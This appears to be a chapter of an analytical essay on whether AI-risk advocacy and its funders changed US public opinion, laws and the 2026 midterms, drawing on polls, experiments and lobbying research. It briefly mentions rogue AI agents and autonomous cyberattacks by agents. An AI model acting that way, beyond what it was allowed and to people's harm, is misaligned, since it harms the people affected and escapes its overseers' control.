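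David Sacks has argued that a network of effective altruist billionaires manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Fortune reported in 2025. If donors had created that distrust by paying for warnings of extinction, people should fear extinction most, but extinction ranked last in the message test. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought immediate harms were more likely, even right after reading about the end of humanity. People who distrust AI mainly talk about jobs, children and relationships, and they can see for themselves that their electricity bills have gone up.

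Concern about extinction was also fairly common before most of the paid videos and influencer campaigns existed. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. However, the April poll came less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, so advocacy could already have affected even these early answers.

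A weaker version of Sacks's charge still stands, and the message test itself is the best evidence for it. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction but recommend talking to the public about jobs and children, because that will create "policy demand". They publish this openly, and they present the everyday harms as real. Still, a voter who supports a law because of a message about her children may not know that the people behind the message had a different danger in mind. If this strategy spreads, the popularity of a message about jobs will no longer show that the campaign behind it isn't motivated by fear of extinction.

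### What people do when they learn who paid

The best experiment on funding disclosure comes from medicine. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American internists, and 269 replied. The summaries described trials of high, medium or low quality. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or nobody as the funder.

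The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-quality trial as after a medium-quality one. When the funder was a company instead of the NIH, the odds were only 0.52 times as high. If half of the doctors would have prescribed the drug after an NIH trial, about a third would have done so after a company trial. The doctors also thought a trial was less rigorous when a company was named as the funder than when no funder was named, although the description of its methods was the same.

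The doctors discounted the best company-funded trials about as much as the worst. This looks like a mistake, or at least a crude shortcut, because a large, well-run trial leaves a funder less room to distort the result and so should lose less credibility. Readers who dismiss a numbered argument about AI because of a grant are doing the same thing to a greater degree.

Taking a public position seems to damage a speaker's credibility less than taking money does. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The post had six versions, ranging from describing a new finding to urging a particular policy. The scientist was about equally credible in five of them, including one that called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations. He lost credibility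 only when he called for more nuclear power stations. With around 200 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The results suggest that audiences care more about which policy a scientist backs than about whether he backs one. An AI researcher might therefore lose no credibility by asking for safety tests but quite a lot by asking for a ban.

Hypocrisy, on the other hand, damages credibility. In two large online surveys for *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) described a researcher who advised people to fly less and save energy at home. People found the advice much less credible and were less inclined to follow it when the researcher had a large carbon footprint, even if they thought climate change was important. A chief executive who warns that AI could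 kill everyone and keeps building it is in a similar position. This may explain why so many people find Amodei's warnings hard to accept, and why Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested impressed them.

### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure can also change what the speaker says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high.

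| Adviser's position | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more suspicious, and they took about $6 off the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, which more than cancelled out the extra discount. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt free to exaggerate once they had admitted the conflict. In later experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted a conflicted adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because they didn't want to seem to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they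 could decide in private.

The second effect probably matters little here, because people reading an essay about AI decide in private what to make of it. The first might matter more, since staff at a think tank that discloses its donors may feel that they have done their duty and argue harder. But nobody pays think tanks according to how much alarm they raise, so the coin-jar experiment is at best a rough guide.

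No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this for AI by randomly varying who delivers a warning or who paid for it. Researchers could easily give people the same short warning about AI with a note saying it was funded by Moskovitz, an AI company, or a university, and do the same with an argument that the danger is exaggerated. They could also include a good and a bad version of each argument, to see whether readers make the doctors' mistake. Until someone does this, claims that a funding story will destroy either side's credibility are guesses based on studies involving doctors, climate scientists and jars of coins.

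Campaigners on both sides already act as if the messenger matters. Humans First, a group that effective altruists helped to start, collected signatures from more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, for a letter asking Trump to approve powerful AI models before their release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, some Trump allies who learnt of the group's origins now wonder whether it is "astroturf", a campaign that only appears to be grassroots.

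The industry side did something similar. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, drew attention to a WIRED investigation of Build American AI, which had used outside vendors to court "left-of-center" influencers whose followers were mostly interested in family and lifestyle. The influencers' advertisements didn't say who paid for them. In both cases, people found out about the funding later. That might do more damage than early disclosure would have, but neither case includes a measurement of the audience's views before and after.

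### The officials' campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the US government drew national attention to the funding of advocacy for AI regulation. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, dates the start to the week of 14 September, when Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. On the 15th, Mizell (2026) reported on the funding for Fox News in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported on the 17th that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called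 the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

The following week a memo circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It names Amodei among the people who built the network, and also his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. Both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement.

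Besides disclosing who pays, the memo brings up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, none of which it ties directly to Amodei. So even if it changed people's minds, nobody could tell whether the funding disclosure or the other material was responsible. Some people outside Trump's party were already receptive to its message. One Democratic donor, who has invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

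### What the polls can and can't show

Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The most detailed breakdown is in *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which reports that Public First conducted the poll from 13 to 15 September. This Public First is a research firm, distinct from the political network of the same name that Anthropic helps to fund.

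| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Almost certain to happen | 17% |
| Large or moderate | 46% |
| Small | 15% |
| None | 7% |
| Didn't answer | About 15% |

This poll can't show whether the campaign worked, because interviewing began the day before Trump's posts and ended before the memo and most of the memes appeared. At best, the 63% describes opinion as the campaign was starting. Showing growth would also require an earlier poll that asked the same question.

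Reports of poll results also need careful wording. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a judgement about risk as fear. The 63% would include both someone who considers a 5% chance of extinction a moderate risk and someone who expects extinction next year. People can also be concerned about something they think is unlikely. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities, which has roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 US adults and estimated that only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. YouGov found 46% concerned about it that same month.

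The figures rise from YouGov's 46% in 2023 to Politico's 63% and then to 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Most of that rise could come from differences in the questions, since Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about a threat to human survival. It also found that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others. In October 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, not stop it. A person can hold either view without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

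Even if concern rose in those weeks, the campaign could still have worked. Suppose 50% of people were worried beforehand, and Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the news about rogue agents would have pushed that to 70% without the campaign. If the campaign held it to 63%, it reduced concern by seven points even though concern rose by 13. The officials launched their campaign because of the same events that were alarming everyone else, so campaigning and concern would have risen together whatever the campaign did.

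The national average may also be the wrong number to look at. A campaign about "Americanism" is presumably aimed at conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures for people concerned that AI will end humanity:

| | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

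The campaign could have produced this pattern by keeping conservatives calm while everyone else grew more worried. The pattern could also have appeared without any campaign, if people had gradually taken their views on AI from their parties since Trump returned to office. Two readings three years apart can't show when the groups separated. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI. But in an earlier YouGov survey about technology in general, from before the campaign, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, so at least part of the gap may be older than the memes.

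A pollster could learn much more by asking the same people one question every week, or by showing the officials' posts to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers. Conservatives' answers would matter most. If the posts made conservatives less worried about AI, and not just more hostile to effective altruists, that would be the first direct evidence that attacking the funders of a warning weakens belief in the danger.

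## Measuring whether advocacy changed policy

Influence on policy needs its own evidence, because public opinion and law can change independently. Attacks on the people who fund warnings about AI could change what conservatives think about it without affecting any law, and a law can change because one governor changed his mind. Much of the existing evidence of policy influence comes from groups claiming credit for it.

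Measuring what advocacy achieved requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Win rates are a poor substitute, because groups choose where to spend and have reason to back likely winners. A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, so it could have had nearly the same record without spending anything.

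Opponents' spending can hide a real effect. If one side's advertisements gain a candidate two points and the other side's lose her two points, the result looks the same as if neither side had spent anything, but either side would have done worse if it had stopped advertising.

Events make the effect of advocacy hard to isolate, as they do with polls, because a break-in by AI agents both brings in donations and alarms legislators. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes members of both parties floating proposals after that summer's cyber incidents. Campos and Schiff point out that risk advocates also get little feedback on which of their strategies work, because some of what they fear may only happen years from now, if at all.

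### What research on lobbying has found

Lobbying money alone predicts little about policy outcomes in Washington. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors took a random sample of 98 issues on which groups had lobbied the federal government and followed them for about four years, interviewing more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy didn't change at all on roughly 60% of the issues. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, and having senior officials as allies was a much better predictor of success.

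Money may still matter, because rich and poor groups often lobbied on the same side, which makes their success hard to compare. Baumgartner and his co-authors also argue that existing policy already reflects the past victories of groups with resources, so those groups mostly need to defend it. For AI, the most useful finding is that defenders of existing law have an advantage, so a group that stops a proposal has shown less influence than one that gets a proposal passed.

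In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff, who co-wrote the chapter with Campos, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested persuasion on legislators. They partnered with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI, expert information or a plainer message, then tracked who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information both drew more engagement than the plainer message, and stories did about as well as expert information, even on such a technical subject.

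Because the assignment was random, the differences can't be due to some legislators having cared more from the start. But clicking on a link requires little of a legislator, and the experiment didn't measure votes.

Experiments on elections are more discouraging for funders. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Effects were easier to find in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't decide most people's votes.

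### California's two bills

Encode co-sponsored Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Safety groups campaigned hard for SB 1047, which suggests that their pressure alone was not enough to get a bill signed.

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the bill changed more than the campaign did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. SB 53 dropped both requirements. It requires developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom also had political cover by then, because the working group he convened after vetoing SB 1047 had favoured transparency, and one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed that bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the rest of the industry fought it less hard, and Congress had still passed no comparable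 law.

Safety groups twice got a law on catastrophic risk onto the agenda, and the companies and the governor did much to limit its requirements. A single comparison can't rule out that Wiener would have written such a bill without the groups.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. AI safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child-safety campaigners and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations.

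The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion, and then abandoned it. Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was bound to fail. Safety groups were one part of a coalition that might well have won without them, and the coalition was defending existing law, which Baumgartner's findings suggest is easier than changing it.

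The victory also didn't settle what states would do about AI. President Trump later signed an executive order against state AI laws, but that didn't settle it either. In *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, Irwin quotes Bores, a New York legislator, pointing out that his state's governor signed his AI safety bill even after the order.

### Early access to new models

The executive order of June 2026 is harder to explain by inertia because it changed policy. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

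Safety groups had for years wanted governments to test models before release, and they wanted it just as much in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Their demand therefore can't by itself explain Washington's growing interest. New models better explain the timing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* attributes that interest to the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. This account is more believable because the Center is an advocacy group and has every reason to credit advocates instead.

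Advocacy may still have shaped the response. Officials who are suddenly alarmed tend to adopt a remedy that somebody has already worked out, and testing before release was one. But a voluntary scheme also suited the companies, so it's impossible to tell from the order's contents whose advice officials took.

### What each side spent on the midterms

Published totals for the 2026 elections differ fivefold. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported $79 million, and White's headline figure was $250 million. They cover different committees and periods:

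| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | All crypto and AI super PACs (White) |
| About $170 million | The crypto share of White's total, which leaves about $80 million for AI |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, using White's tracker) |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs for or against candidates, up to 6 November (Gage) |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, in primaries only (Sledge) |

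The gap between $79 million and $72.3 million probably comes from different decisions about which committees count as AI groups. The committee You Can Push Back, for example, gets its money from a crypto billionaire but spends it mainly on AI regulation.

Gage splits the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Both figures are lower than the $28.4 million and $48 million reported for mid-October, although total spending can't go down. The October figure for the safety side included individual donors, and the counts for the industry side must also differ slightly. Totals can vary even for a single race, with estimates of the AI money behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, running from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

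All these sums are small compared with other spending on the election. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts outside spending on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, about 2% of it by the AI groups.

Little of the AI groups' money went to races that could have changed who controlled Congress. Days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, says that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, but her figure includes spending by the crypto industry, which put $64 million into the Ohio Senate race alone.

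### Wins, losses and the Bores primary

During the primaries, CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. In November, the group lost all three competitive races it entered: Graham's in South Carolina, Aaron Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. Most of its other candidates were in safe seats, so its primary record was weak evidence of its influence.

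Candidates backed by Public First won 10 of 17 races. Gage names nine of those who ran in general elections, and party predicts the result for eight of them. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. Public First supported all nine, so its support can't explain why some won and others lost.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little on policy.

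Leading the Future may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). This is weak evidence of a backlash, because Calvin is on the safety side and candidates often gain support as voters get to know them.

A super PAC may care less about one seat than about frightening other politicians. Irwin predicted before the primary that a defeat for Bores would make Democrats more fearful of regulating AI. The prediction doesn't seem to have come true. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Deterrence could still have worked on legislators who quietly dropped a bill, but nobody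 has counted such cases.

Safety donors had already learnt that campaign spending doesn't guarantee a win. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* notes that Carrick Flynn lost an Oregon primary in 2022 despite more than $10 million in support from a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried funded.

### Eleven targets and eleven defeats

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance both attacked candidates close to the industry. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten different candidates lost.

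A perfect record is less impressive if the targets were likely to lose anyway. Suppose the advertisements had no effect and each target had a 90% chance of losing. The chance that all 11 would lose is 0.9 multiplied by itself 11 times, or 31%. The table gives the chances for other assumptions:

| Each target's chance of losing anyway | All 11 lose | All ten lose, counting Husted once |
|---|---|---|
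| 95% | 57% | 60% |
| 90% | 31% | 35% |
| 70% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The calculation at 70% makes the streak look like stronger evidence that the groups made a difference than it is, because it assumes that the races were independent. In a wave year they aren't. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats also gained at least seven Senate seats, including their first win in Kansas since 1932.

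Suppose there was an even chance of a wave, and each target had a 95% chance of losing in a wave and a 45% chance otherwise. Each target's overall chance of losing is still 70%, but the chance that all ten lose is now about 30%, ten times the figure in the table, because one national swing can defeat them all.

On that assumption, even if the advertisements made defeat certain, the streak would be only about 3.3 times as likely as if they did nothing. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the advertisements were this powerful should raise that estimate to about 27%.

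Some of the spending also came very late. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million campaign against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas 11 days before the vote. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) described another $4 million for four House races five days before it.

A few of the targets had a real chance of winning, however. The races in Arizona, Montana and California were still too close to call the morning after the election. The California race is the most interesting because Jimmy Gomez is a Democrat, so a swing towards his party can't explain his defeat. A local study of that race might reveal more about Guardrails Alliance's influence than studies of all the other defeats combined.

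Comparing the targeted districts with similar ones that neither group entered would help less than one might hope, because candidates in many of those districts were also running their own advertisements about technology companies. Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have chosen the message without testing it first. Their choice shows that campaign professionals believed in the message. But most of the advertisements Tech Oversight found were about data centres, the cost of living and corruption, so if they worked, it was with a different message from the one about extinction.

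Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people aren't reliable judges of why they voted as they did. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) also lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption among voters' reasons for punishing Republicans. It reports a prediction that Congress will pass a law on frontier models early in 2027. If that happens, the groups will claim credit for a majority that the Democratic wave might have produced without them.

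### The case for quiet expert work

Some funders of work on AI risk think public argument achieves less than it seems to. They think most concrete progress has come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Their examples of this progress include government AI safety institutes, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, and limits on exports of advanced chips.

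This fits the research on lobbying, in which allies in government mattered more than money. It also makes the funders look good, since they have paid for much of this work, and outsiders find it hard to check because so much of the work happens in private. Each example could have had another cause. The United States had reasons to restrict chip exports to China that were unrelated to AI escaping control, and a company may adopt a safety policy to reassure customers or head off regulation.

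No one can cleanly separate public argument from quiet work, because public argument may have recruited the people who later worked quietly. The same funders acknowledge that writing about AI risk influenced many of these experts years earlier, and that a lack of political will is now the biggest obstacle.

### Whether the warnings helped start the race

Early warnings that could inspire experts could also inspire people to build the technology. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that risk advocates brought about the race they feared by persuading ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful.

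The connections between AI safety advocates and the leading AI labs are well documented. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up AI and turned to the dangers in 2005. Landau-Taylor adds that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, months before they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. Campos runs a safety group, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the movement's part in this.

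These facts show that risk advocates helped particular companies, but not that the advocates made AI arrive sooner. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build AGI and might have found another investor. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and large technology companies were already investing heavily in AI. Still, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT intensified the competition, so it is plausible that the warnings sped up AI development by months or years.

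Landau-Taylor says he raised this possibility with leading advocates in 2013, and that they accepted it without arguing that the benefits would outweigh the harm. If his recollection is accurate, the advocates can't call the outcome unforeseeable. This doesn't weaken their argument about the danger, since they could be right about it and still have helped to cause it.

Credit and blame should require the same standard of proof. If advocates claim credit for SB 53 because safety groups sponsored it, they also have to accept some responsibility for OpenAI on similar evidence. Critics who blame advocates for OpenAI can't also claim that the advocates' warnings never influenced anyone.

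Landau-Taylor also predicted that a US government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes instead of regulating it to a halt. The June 2026 order fits this prediction only loosely. Early access lets officials learn what a new model can do before foreign governments find out, but voluntary inspection falls far short of a state weapons programme.
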